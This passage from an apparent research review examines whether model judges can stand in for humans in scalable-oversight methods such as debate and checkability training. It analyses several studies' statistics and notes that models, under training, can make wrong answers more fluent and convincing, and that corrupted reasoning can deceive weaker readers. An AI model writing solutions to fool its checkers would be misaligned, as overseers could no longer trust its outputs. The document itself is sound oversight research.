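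### Missing information instead of missing ability

The experiment is weaker evidence about checkability than its closely matched procedures might suggest, because its judges could have understood the story but weren't shown it. A model judge that could read the full text was right 92.5% of the time. In checkability training, the verifier sees the whole problem and solution, and the hard part is working out whether the steps are right.

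Debaters can supply information that the judge lacks. If one of them quotes the sentence that settles the question, and a program confirms that the sentence is in the story, the judge has little left to check. Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common cause, present in 67% of cases, was that the debater with the right answer had picked poor evidence.

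Model judges were less accurate without the verified quotations, because debaters could then invent things more easily. The judges were more accurate when they saw only the quotations than when they also saw the arguments, so the persuasive prose hindered them overall. A mathematical solution has no equivalent of a verified quotation unless a program checks the steps, and then there is less need for a human reader.

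Khan and colleagues also tried debate where the judge had all the information, and it mostly failed. With GPT-4 as both judge and debaters, debate did worse than ordinary prompting on nine of ten benchmarks. As a judge, Claude 2 gained nothing from debates between copies of the stronger GPT-4, and the researchers suspected that it couldn't weigh the arguments well enough. Unfortunately, they did not run these tests with people, even though this setup is much closer to the situation of someone checking a solution.

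### Model judges alone

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues covered this gap with nine tasks, including grade-school mathematics, but only with model judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout. The harder test is whether debate beats letting the judge answer alone. It did on tasks with a hidden text, except for the weakest judge. On text-only tasks where nothing was hidden, the result depended on the judge:

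| Model judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference (p = 0.10) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, also the debater | Worse |

The researchers considered the middle two rows the most informative, since Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. Even so, if this ranking changes from one judge model to another, a result from a single model is little evidence of what the ranking would be with human judges.

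People might also judge debates differently from models. Kenton and colleagues suspected that standard training prepares models to answer questions directly and gives them less practice at judging debates. Asking the models to reason before giving a verdict also tended to reduce their accuracy or make no difference, perhaps because they then ignored the debaters' better reasoning. People have plenty of experience of listening to two sides of an argument, and they probably can't judge one without reasoning about it.

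*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later study, helps explain the mixed results. It used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, again with nothing hidden. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The baseline was a form of consultancy in which the proposer defended its own solution, so it never had to argue for an answer it had not chosen.

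In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic raised the judges' scores by 14 to 16 points on macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and wrong solutions equally. One of these gains was only 7 points with a simpler prompt. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. The false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairings.

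According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when two conditions held. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the pairings where debate helped, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct post-debate verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In one pairing where it didn't help, this share fell from 82% with consultancy to 31% with debate. The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the results can't show which matters more.

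It is unclear which group of judges people would resemble. Someone with nine minutes might check the critic's counterexample, while someone with 45 seconds might take the critic's word for it. A model judge that always checks would then be a poor substitute for the hurried reader, even if the two were similarly accurate when judging solutions without a critic.

### Debates about facts that the judge might know

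Two newer studies with people complicate the story experiment's finding that people were more accurate than models under every procedure. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it at about 60%.

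Consultancy went badly because people often believed a consultant who was wrong. The published counts imply that people ended up agreeing with the consultant in 63% of the sessions where it was wrong, compared with 84% where it was right. About half of the people who started with the right answer changed their minds when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

Model judges were right 69.8% of the time after debate, almost exactly as often as people. Giving the models personas that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs raised their accuracy to 78.5%, further from that of people.

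Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debate helped people judge claims more accurately but did not reliably help model judges. They wrote claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology and had Claude Opus 4.5 debate them. Each participant judged only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier ones. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), but did not improve with consultancy. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be chance (p = 0.068).

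However, the researchers balanced the participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic, whereas these two models already knew most of the answers. A judge who is right 85% of the time has little room to improve and more room to get worse. The human sample was also small, since the percentages correspond to 92 people judging debates and 80 judging consultancies. The study is good evidence that a model judge's response to debate can differ from people's, but it doesn't show how people would compare with a model that knew as little as they did.

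| Study | Subject of the debates | People correct after debate | Models correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden stories | 88% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 | 70% | 70%, or 79% with personas |
| Carro and colleagues | Science and technology | 58% | 79% and 90% |

The models probably did better in the last row because they had learned relevant facts in training, which didn't help with obscure stories. People's accuracy therefore can't be estimated by adjusting a model judge's accuracy by a fixed amount. Even whether to adjust it up or down depends on what the model and the people already know.

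People and models also differ in how much they gain from pooling verdicts. Khan and colleagues found that combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after debate from 88% to at least 95%, and also raised it after consultancy. Combining repeated verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo raised accuracy by 4 points after debate and not at all after consultancy. The model's smaller gains could be because one model tends to repeat its own mistakes, but Carro and colleagues also tried panels of different models. In their study, weighted voting significantly improved people's accuracy, but none of the group procedures significantly improved the models'.

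### Ratings of the same speeches

All these comparisons use average accuracy rather than agreement on individual questions. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of individual items, but it rated the quality of speeches rather than the correctness of answers. It used 631 opening speeches on controversial topics, some by expert debaters and others by older computer systems. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how well it supported its side, and 23 models then rated the same speeches.

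The researchers measured how well pairs of human raters agreed, then substituted a model for one member of each pair to see whether it could replace a person. Some models agreed with the remaining person about as well as another person did, and Qwen-72B did slightly better. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did consistently worse.

Here too, the models' rankings matched people's better than their scores did. The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, mostly to machine-written speeches. Qwen-72B gave speeches by human experts about 4 on average, as people did, but gave those written by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points below people's average. If a speech needed a 3 to pass, the typical GPT-2 speech would pass with people and fail with the model. A verifier that accepts or rejects solutions also applies a pass mark,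 so it could rank solutions in the same order as people and still accept far fewer of them, or far more.

Which model agrees best with people can depend on the statistic used. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 agreed with people better than the 70-billion version on kappa, but its ranking of the speeches was less like theirs. Using the same part of the scale as people raises a model's kappa, while a rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. A study that reports only one of these statistics could favour a stand-in for human judges that doesn't suit its purpose.

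Sternlicht and colleagues then used their five best model judges to rate new speeches by GPT-4.1, and all five preferred them to the speeches by human experts. No people rated the new speeches, and the researchers acknowledged that human ratings might differ and that the models might have been responding to the tidy structure of GPT-4.1's writing. The models' agreement with people on older speeches is only limited evidence that people would share this preference, because their scores had differed most from people's on machine-written speeches.

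## Model raters and human raters on the same solutions

Researchers who want to replace human raters with models need to know whether both give the same verdicts on the same solutions. To compare them, Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates and three small commercial models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) judge answers to 40 mathematics problems, with and without the written justification.

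The problems were about as hard as those in the American Mathematics Competitions for high-school students. Half of the 40 answers were correct. Each student judged eight answers seeing only the question and final answer, and eight others seeing the full justification as well. They had up to four minutes for each, with a warning after three, and could not use paper or a calculator. Students earned more if their judgments were more accurate.

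Students had to pass a test on checking the same kind of solutions to take part, so they were fairly capable readers. The models gave verdicts either immediately or after reasoning in a scratchpad of up to 256 tokens.

| What the rater saw | Models, immediate verdict | Models, after reasoning | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 55.0% correct | 85.0% correct | 83.6% correct |
| Question, answer and justification | 84.8% correct | 90.8% correct | 80.9% correct |

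The justifications raised the models' accuracy by 30 percentage points when they had no scratchpad, but did not raise the students' accuracy at all.

### Four judgements out of 152

The students' results are not evidence for Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that justifications can hurt. The 19 students made 152 judgements in each condition, and the percentages correspond to 127 correct without the justification and 123 with it. If the judgements are independent, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 11 percentage points to a gain of about 6.

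The students also had little room to improve, since they were already right 84% of the time. People who could not solve these problems might have gained much more from the justifications, but the entry test probably excluded most of them.

As in the OpenAI study, the published accuracy figures combine correct and wrong answers. With equal numbers of each, the students could have accepted up to 38% of the wrong answers after reading the justifications.

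### A justification as working space

The models' starting accuracy was low partly because of how Zhu and colleagues chose the problems. They used the models' immediate verdicts to select ten correct and ten wrong answers that the models accepted, and ten correct and ten wrong answers that the models rejected. Accuracy without a justification was therefore bound to be close to 50%, and almost any better way of judging these answers would have raised it.

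The scratchpad alone raised accuracy to 85.0%, almost exactly as much as the justification alone did. A justification supplies the intermediate results that a model can't write down when it has to answer immediately. The students could do some of this work in their heads, so they may not have needed the justification.

Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, found a similar effect. Llama 3.1 70B, a fairly large model, correctly answered only 304 of 833 grade-school problems from the question alone. Given another model's correct reasoning, it answered about 99% of the rest correctly, so it apparently had no trouble with the arithmetic once it had the steps.

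Checkability training calls for caution because the prover could make a solution easier for a small verifier to judge by writing out every intermediate result, including those a person would find obvious. A person would then have more to read and might gain nothing from it. The added detail could also help both, as when the prover writes out a multiplication that is hard to do mentally. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues doesn't show how often each happens, because they didn't vary the amount of detail in the justifications.

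### What a kappa of 0.5 means

Zhu and colleagues measured agreement between models and students with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose a student and a model each accept 20 of 40 answers and give the same verdict on 30. If each had picked 20 answers at random, they would have agreed on 20 on average. So

κ = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5.

They achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

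For immediate verdicts without a justification, the average kappa between models and students was 0.065. In the other three conditions it was between 0.48 and 0.50. Zhu and colleagues took this to mean that models approximate people once their capability is similar.

But two accurate raters will often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. Geirhos and colleagues accounted for this by calculating the agreement expected by chance from each side's accuracy. The kappa in the student experiment corrects only for how often each rater says "correct".

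The amount of agreement to expect from accuracy alone is easy to calculate. Suppose half the answers are correct, and two raters with accuracies a and b are equally accurate on correct and wrong answers. If their mistakes have nothing to do with each other, then

κ = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

Two raters who are each right 90% of the time would have a kappa of 0.64. The table shows kappa calculated the same way from the accuracies of the models and students.

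| Models' condition | Observed kappa | Kappa expected from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| No justification, immediate | 0.065 | 0.07 |
| No justification, after reasoning | 0.481 | 0.47 |
| With justification, immediate | 0.501 | 0.43 |
| With justification, after reasoning | 0.488 | 0.50 |

The observed values are about what we would expect if the models' mistakes were unrelated to the students'. The largest difference, 0.07, is roughly one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence that the models can predict which solutions will mislead a person. Models and students were often right about the same answers, but that was bound to happen because both were right more than 80% of the time.

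The experiment is too small to rule out some overlap between the students' mistakes and the models'. It would be useful to compare the agreement between students and models with the agreement between pairs of students, which Zhu and colleagues could calculate because at least three students judged each answer in each condition. If students often made the same mistakes as each other but not as the models, the models would be poor substitutes for students even with a kappa of 0.5.

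### A score that balances easy and hard answers

Zhu and colleagues used the models to calculate a "balanced verifiability" score for much larger sets of answers. They first had a model reason about each answer and judge it without seeing the justification. They then sorted the answers into four groups by whether the answer was correct and whether the model's verdict was right. Finally, a model read the justification and gave an immediate verdict.

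| | Verdict was right without the justification | Verdict was wrong without the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The rater should still accept it | The justification should persuade the rater to accept it |
| Wrong answer | The rater should still reject it | The justification should reveal the error |

The score is the average of the four accuracies after the rater has read the justification:

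v_bal = ¼ (v_TP + v_FN + v_TN + v_FP).

The four terms cover the rater's original decisions in this order: correct answers accepted, correct answers rejected, wrong answers rejected, and wrong answers accepted.

For answers to grade-school questions from Tulu 3.1 8B, a small open model, the four accuracies were 98%, 90%, 77% and 51%, which gives a score of 0.79. A rater who accepts everything scores 0.5, regardless of how often the model is right. With the justification, the raters caught only about half of the errors they had missed without it.

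The score is the rater's accuracy when given the justification, weighted so that easy and hard answers count equally. It doesn't measure how much the justification improved the rater's judgement, so a rater who ignored the justification and solved every problem would score 1. Having the raters answer immediately makes this less likely but does not prevent it.

### More accurate models and harder-to-catch errors

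Zhu and colleagues reported that neither further training nor stronger models reliably improved verifiability. To study the effect of training, they followed two small models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, through successive stages. Each started as a general-purpose model, then went through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate example responses, and preference optimization, in which it learned from pairs of better and worse responses. A final stage produced the released models.

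The paper's conclusion that verifiability stayed flat is hard to reconcile with its own tables. From the initial model to the released one, the score rose by 0.05 to 0.13 for both models on all four benchmarks. Most of the gain came from raters accepting more correct answers. They rejected wrong answers about as well as before on most benchmarks, but less well for Tulu in mathematics.

The effect of preference optimization is clearer when correct and wrong answers are considered separately. The percentages in the next table are averages of the two relevant cells, before and after this stage.

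| Model and benchmark | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, grade-school | 91% → 93% | 79% → 71% | 0.854 → 0.823 |
| Tulu, competition | 75% → 83% | 76% → 72% | 0.755 → 0.779 |
| OLMo, grade-school | 86% → 87% | 73% → 69% | 0.799 → 0.782 |
| OLMo, competition | 62% → 74% | 82% → 80% | 0.719 → 0.773 |

The raters accepted more correct answers and more wrong ones. The same happened on the two benchmarks of factual questions. Rejection of wrong answers fell by 2 to 8 points in all eight cases, yet the balanced score rose in six of them. The score is designed to prevent correct answers from hiding missed errors, but it can still rise when raters miss more errors because it averages the acceptance rate for correct answers with the rejection rate for wrong ones.

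Zhu and colleagues suggested that preference optimization makes wrong answers more fluent, which removes clues to their errors. That would fit the human results from Wen and colleagues, whose evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained on a learned reward. But, as in the OpenAI study, a better model's remaining mistakes are probably on harder questions, so they may be harder to catch regardless of how the model writes.

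The comparison of stronger and weaker models has the same problem, but worse. On grade-school problems, four models that Zhu and colleagues called "frontier" scored between 0.57 and 0.65, while three small models scored between 0.76 and 0.80. But the strong models made very few mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 was right on 95.9% of a sample of 200 questions, so half of its score depended on about eight wrong answers, and on competition problems it depended on about three. If the answer key was wrong about even one or two of those answers, raters who accepted them would have been right but lost points.

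The version of Qwen3 tested as a "frontier" model had 8 billion parameters, about as many as the small models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size. The trend also has exceptions, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which answered 90% of the competition problems correctly and had the highest verifiability score of all seven models. The results support the conclusion that a more accurate model doesn't necessarily write justifications that make its errors easier to catch, but they are weaker evidence that greater ability makes justifications worse.

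### Rewriting the same solution

If presentation were the main obstacle, rewriting a justification more clearly should help. Zhu and colleagues had a small model rewrite the justifications in three styles: numbered steps, formal prose and a simpler version without repetition. The final answers stayed the same, and the model raters judged the rewrites.

None of the styles helped consistently. On competition problems, the changes in the balanced score ranged from −0.02 to +0.03. On grade-school problems, all three styles lowered the score for all three models tested, by up to 0.08. The raters also became 6 to 19 points worse at catching errors they had originally missed. Tidier writing apparently made some of these wrong answers more convincing.

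Adding information worked better. In one method, a model compared the solution with several other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08 for all three models on both mathematics benchmarks. For factual questions, annotations from a stronger model that checked each claim had a similar effect. Making uncertain answers sound less confident did little, because the models' confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong.

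These results all come from model raters. Numbered steps might help a person who loses track of a long paragraph, even if they don't help a model.

### Layouts that helped people find errors

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, found that changing the layout of solutions made people much better at checking them. They randomly assigned 125 undergraduates to one of four layouts of solutions to grade-school problems. Each student judged ten solutions with no time limit and had to say which step contained the error in any solution they thought was wrong.

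The plain layout showed the whole solution as text. The other three showed it as text in highlighted steps, lines of pseudocode, or a graph with arrows connecting the quantities. These three had buttons for moving through the solution.

| Layout | Correct verdicts | Errors located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
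| Interactive pseudocode | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The differences in time were not significant, nor were the differences in verdict accuracy among the three interactive layouts. Zhou and colleagues reported the same overall test statistic for verdicts, error location and time, which is probably a copying mistake. In their separate comparisons with plain text, each interactive layout still did better on verdicts and error location.

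The verdict figures are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any layout. Students' accuracy would have risen even if the interactive layouts just made them more suspicious. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged the imbalance and explained that a balanced test covering all nine types of error would have needed 18 solutions and might have tired the students.

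Error location is better evidence, because someone who rejects a solution without understanding it hasn't identified the faulty step. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a random guess would be right about 14% to 25% of the time. The rise from 66.1% to 85.2% with the graph therefore suggests that people actually found more errors. But there was only one correct solution per student, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the layouts also led people to reject more correct solutions.

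### Highlights that made wrong answers more believable

Another experiment found that a visual aid could make people worse at catching errors. In *HoT*, short for "highlighted chain of thought", a model highlights the facts in a question and uses matching colours where its solution refers to them. The researchers showed 63 students either the highlighted solutions or the same solutions with the highlights removed. The problems were grade-school mathematics and questions about short passages, and half the solutions were wrong. The students had up to two minutes for each solution.

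| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 27.8% | 45.2% |
| Average time | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |

The students worked faster with highlights but accepted many more wrong solutions. Their ability to tell correct solutions from wrong ones (d′) fell from about 1.4 to 1.1, so they did not just become more trusting. If the published ranges are standard deviations across students, chance probably doesn't explain the rise in acceptance of wrong solutions, but it could explain the rise for correct ones.

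The researchers argued that highlights would still improve accuracy in practice because models are usually right. By their figures, highlights would improve accuracy if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Even then, the gain would come from people accepting more correct solutions, and they would still miss more errors.

### How much of the difference is interactivity

Interactivity is one possible reason Zhou and colleagues found a benefit, whereas simple rewriting did not help and highlights did harm. A reader who moves through a solution one step at a time may be less likely to skim past an error. The model raters received only text, so they could not have benefited in this way.

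But the interactive layouts also put the problem beside the solution, used colours for the quantities and added a summary of the important facts and numbers. If a solution used the wrong number, a student could notice the conflict with the summary. The summary is closer to extra information, which did help the model raters, than to a change of style. Zhou and colleagues had no static version with the same colours and summary, so their experiment can't show how much the buttons contributed.

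The colours alone probably don't explain the benefit, given the results of the highlighting experiment. But the students who used the interactive layouts had a different task from the people in that experiment. They had unlimited time, saw mostly wrong solutions and had to name the faulty step. These conditions encourage careful checking and may have kept the colours from making people too trusting. The conditions can't explain the advantage over plain text, though, because the students with plain text had the same task.

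The best explanation for now is that the changes together helped people check the solutions, but we don't know how much of the benefit came from interactivity. Testing the plain layout, a static version with the summary and colours, and the interactive version on the same balanced set of solutions would separate the effect of interactivity from that of the summary and colours.

Model raters would be a poor substitute for people in that test. *HoT* also tested whether highlights helped a model judge and found no clear evidence that they did. A developer relying on that result could have concluded that highlights were harmless.

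### Legibility scores based only on weak models

Some newer measures define legibility without reference to people. Roytburg and colleagues' measure, "transfer utility", is a weak model's average accuracy when it tries to finish a problem from longer and longer parts of a stronger model's reasoning. If the weak model is right 20% of the time after seeing a quarter of the reasoning, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 100% after all of it, the score is 55%.

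Reasoning that opened with "the answer is 5" would score very well without explaining anything. Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a second score for how evenly the useful information is spread through the text. They also repeated the main measurement without the parts where the answer had already appeared, and the rankings stayed fairly similar.

The most accurate of the twelve models, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh on the main score. More accurate models tended to have slightly lower transfer utility (a correlation of −0.39). This resembles the finding that stronger models did not have better balanced verifiability, but the two scores measure different things, since a weak model can use reasoning to reach the right answer without being able to spot an error in it.

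Transfer utility also doesn't measure reading time. The second-place model averaged 5,716 tokens per problem, which would take a person around 17 minutes to read. Gemma 3 12B, in seventh place, averaged 686. Someone with only a few minutes to check a solution might prefer the lower-ranked model. Roytburg and colleagues report length separately, so the trade-off is visible in their results.

They found that transfer utility helped predict how well weak models could check reasoning in mathematics and logic, though less so for reasoning that depended on facts. They also checked by hand two other measures, one for repetition and one for changes of strategy. They did not report a comparison between transfer utility and human readers.

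Aggarwal and colleagues use the word "verifiability" for something else again. An earlier version of their paper proposed scores for "reusability" and "verifiability", and the current one has three:

- Verifiability is how often a second model reaches the same answer as the first after reading its reasoning.
- Correctability is how often correct reasoning changes the second model's answer from wrong to right.
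- Deceptiveness is how often deliberately corrupted reasoning changes its answer from right to wrong.

The first score counts agreement on wrong answers as a success. On grade-school problems it averaged 96.6%, but a reader who copied every conclusion without checking would score 100%. The score measures whether the reasoning communicates its conclusion, which is necessary for checking but not enough. The researchers also told the second model to use the reasoning it was given, which encouraged it to agree.

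Deceptiveness is closer to the false acceptance rate. On grade-school problems, corrupted reasoning changed an average of 49% of the readers' right answers to wrong ones. The figure was 77% when Phi-4-Reasoning wrote the corrupted version and 15% when a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model did. The readers, all of them models, broadly agreed on which writers were most misleading. The study also had two people judge whether the corrupted reasoning was coherent, but it didn't test whether the reasoning would deceive them.

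## Expert and lay checkers

OpenAI's contractors had the ability to solve the problems but not enough time, so their results may not apply to people who couldn't solve them however long they had. Kirchner and colleagues did not report the contractors' mathematical background, so readers can't use the published figures to compare skilled and unskilled contractors.

Checking a proof you could never have written is a different problem from checking one in a hurry, and the difference matters if the method is to help people check systems more capable than themselves.

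### Too little time and too little skill

Zhang and colleagues included time and skill separately in their theory of how people check a model's claims. They write the chance that a person carries out a check correctly as

c = f(t, s) · exp(−ℓ / r(s)),

where t is the effort the person spends, s is their expertise, and ℓ is the cognitive load, meaning how much they have to read and keep in mind. The term f lies between 0 and 1 and rises with effort and expertise, and r rises with expertise. The formula is an illustration, and Zhang and colleagues did not fit it to data from people.

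Suppose an accountant has 45 seconds to check a calculation with percentages. Her f is 0.70 because she is rushed, and her load term is 0.98 because the material is easy for her, so she is right about 69% of the time. A man who never learned percentages has all afternoon to check the same calculation. His f is 0.98 and his load term is 0.70, so he is also right about 69% of the time. If both get as much time as they want, f rises to 1, and the accountant is right 98% of the time while the man is right only 70% of the time.

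A small verifier is more like a person who never learned percentages than a contractor checking solutions in a hurry. It has no deadline and scores the whole solution, but the method assumes that it can't solve the problem alone. Its mistakes therefore come mainly from steps it can't follow, while a hurried contractor also misses errors in steps they never reached.

These two weaknesses can call for different writing. More explanation helps a reader who can't follow a step, but it adds text for a reader who has only 45 seconds. The prover's reward didn't directly penalise solutions that took a long time to read. Still, the conflict can't have been severe in practice, because the contractors became faster over the rounds of checkability training.

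The verifier isn't much like a lay reader either. It learned from labelled solutions to half of a training set that included about 100,000 machine-written problems. Lay readers have no such training, but they have everyday knowledge, such as that a father can't be 385 years old. Some readers may also be unable to check a text however clearly it is written. When training failed with the smallest verifier, Kirchner and colleagues suggested that checking might be impossible for a model that limited. The same could be true of most people checking a research-level proof.

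### Programs that people could repair

*Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) directly compares experts and non-experts. The study aimed to make a model's output more useful to the person checking it, and tested whether people could repair a faulty program more easily if a model first split it into parts.

The researchers first needed a measure of how useful a particular split was. They defined its assistive value as

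η = ∫₀ᵀ q(t) dt,

where q(t) is the share of tests that the program passes after a person has worked on it for t minutes. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests at the start and a programmer has 30 minutes. If she fixes it completely after 10 minutes, η is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 24. If she needs 25 minutes, it is 0.4 × 25 + 1 × 5 = 15. The measure therefore rewards both a successful repair and a quick one.

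The training signal came from records of people's repairs:

1. Several models split each program in five different ways.
2. Programmers repaired the different versions and wrote down how the split had helped or hindered them.
3. The researchers chose five pairs of versions in which one had been much easier to repair and the programmers' comments explained why.
4. GPT-4 received these pairs as examples in its prompt. It used them to criticise a new split, rewrite it, and choose the most helpful version.

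No small verifier was involved. A program checked that each new version gave the same outputs as the original on the tests, so splitting could not fix the errors unnoticed.

Thirty programmers, mostly college students, worked for a total of 177 hours. The 11 experts could solve problems that the practice site LeetCode rates as hard, and six of them had won medals at national or international olympiads in informatics. The 19 non-experts could solve medium problems but rarely hard ones. The test used 30 competition problems that GPT-4's programs had failed to solve.

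| | Original program | Program split with the learned method |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired by experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |
| Repaired by non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |

The percentages correspond to 17 of the 30 programs for experts without help and 27 with it, and to 9 and 19 for non-experts. Non-experts with help therefore did about as well as experts without it. Both gains were statistically significant (p < 0.01), but with 30 problems their exact size is uncertain.

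People also worked faster. Non-experts took 12 minutes instead of 40 to get their programs to pass an average of 68% of the tests. The researchers calculated that the method made non-experts 3.3 times as fast and experts 2.4 times as fast.

The programmers had no strict deadline. They could stop once the program passed every test or after 30 minutes, and many continued well past 30 minutes. The researchers' reported times for repairing the original programs are at least 68 minutes for experts and at least 74 for non-experts. Lack of skill was therefore a bigger obstacle than in the OpenAI study, though some people may have given up on programs they could have fixed eventually.

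Both groups repaired ten more programs with the method, so the experts stayed eight ahead of the lay checkers. If the extra structure hindered the experts, its benefits outweighed the hindrance.

### Why a good split was hard to recognise

Programmers who compared two versions without repairing them picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 picked correctly 66.7% of the time without examples and 78.1% with examples from the repair records. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, reached only 62.5% with examples.

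This complicates using a small model in place of a person. Checkability training needs a verifier weak enough to depend on the explanation, but in this experiment the weaker model was a poorer guide to what would help people. A model may need to be quite capable to predict where a person will struggle.

Wen and colleagues also tried a fixed rule that put every conditional statement and loop into its own function. On problems from APPS, the rule produced an average of 4.5 functions per program, compared with 3.1 for the learned method, and the functions were simpler by a standard measure of code complexity. Yet people repaired fewer programs with the rule than with the learned method. The more successful splits followed the logic of the task, for instance by separating unusual inputs from the main calculation. A prover that writes out every small step could have the same problem.

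Splitting GPT-4's programs for APPS problems to help people check them also raised GPT-3.5's accuracy in judging them, from 6.1% to 22.4%. Accuracy this low makes sense only if nearly all the programs judged were wrong, and the figures match 6 and 22 of the 98 wrong programs in the sample of 120. If only those programs were counted, GPT-3.5 still accepted more than three quarters of them after the split. The result suggests that some of the same changes help both people and weak models, but the text was adapted for people and then tested on a model, which is the opposite of what checkability training does.

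The experiment provides less evidence about whether people can recognise an error. The programmers were asked to debug, so they had good reason to expect a fault, and they could submit their code to see how many tests it passed. They didn't have to decide whether to trust a program, so the experiment gives no false acceptance rate. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested the method on subtle errors that people tend to overlook, or with novice programmers or people who can't program.

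### Detail that helps novices and hinders experts

Research on teaching suggests that experts may need different text from lay readers. In *expertise reversal*, a way of presenting material that helps novices stops helping more knowledgeable learners, or makes them do worse. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* describes studies in which readers who knew little about a subject understood a more detailed text better, while knowledgeable readers understood a less detailed one better. It also describes a study in which a long written explanation of an equation did not help advanced students, who could understand the equation without it.

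The usual explanation, set out in *Rethinking pre-training*, is redundancy. Experts already have organised knowledge of the subject, so a detailed explanation repeats what they know and still takes effort to process. Novices need the detail to build that knowledge.

The experiment in *The Effects of Temporal Contiguity and Expertise on Acquisition of Tactical Movements* compared five ways of presenting the same kind of material. Its statistics imply that 20 novices and 17 experts took part. Novices recalled significantly more when the material was presented in small steps than in large ones (p < 0.001). The effect of format depended on expertise, F(4,140) = 13.28, p < 0.001, and this interaction accounted for about 27% of the variation in recall that other effects left unexplained. The interaction could mean that experts recalled more with large steps, or only that small steps helped them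 less than they helped novices.

The effect seems to depend on the subject. According to *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy*, in fields where problems follow rules, worked examples lose their advantage as learners improve and then start to hinder them. In less structured fields, such as legal or clinical cases, advanced learners may continue to benefit. Checkability training has been tested on people only with grade-school arithmetic, which is one of the most rule-based subjects and so one where a reversal is most likely.

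This research measures learning, not checking. A student can skip an explanation they don't need, but a checker who skips a sentence may miss an error. Redundant detail could therefore slow an expert down more when checking than when learning. But an expert who can solve the problem at a glance may not need to read the steps.

### Why the olympiad medallists still benefited

Expertise depends on the task, and the expert programmers failed to repair 43% of the original programs. They were therefore not experts at these problems in the sense used in research on teaching, so their results are not good evidence against expertise reversal, even though programming also follows rules.

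The results for easier problems fit this explanation. Splitting made little difference on problems that non-experts could repair in under 25 minutes, and a large difference on those that took them more than 40. Part of the contrast could be chance. If non-experts happened to be slow on some of the original programs by chance, people working on the split versions would tend to look faster even if splitting did nothing.

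In the theory of Zhang and colleagues, greater expertise can remove the advantage of splitting a task. In one of their examples, a person checks the product of two matrices, aiming to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time. They can multiply the matrices themselves or do five smaller checks. Each smaller check tests the product with random numbers and, if done correctly, catches a wrong product at least half the time.

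| Method | Most wrong products accepted | Fewest correct products accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Five small checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| Direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Direct multiplication with half the cognitive load | 3.4% | 96.6% |

At first, only the five small checks meet both targets. If the load of direct multiplication is halved, direct multiplication also meets both, and it accepts more correct products than the small checks do. Doubling r(s) in the formula has the same effect on the load term as halving ℓ, so a sufficiently expert person would not need to split the task. The loads are assumptions, but the example shows how splitting a task in the same way can help one person and be unnecessary for another.

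### What each view predicts for checkability training

The repair experiment suggests that dividing a solution into well-chosen steps helps both experts and non-experts. Expertise reversal suggests that steps spelled out for a small verifier will help people who can't solve the problem and slow down those who can. The two predictions differ most for people who can solve the problem but have little time.
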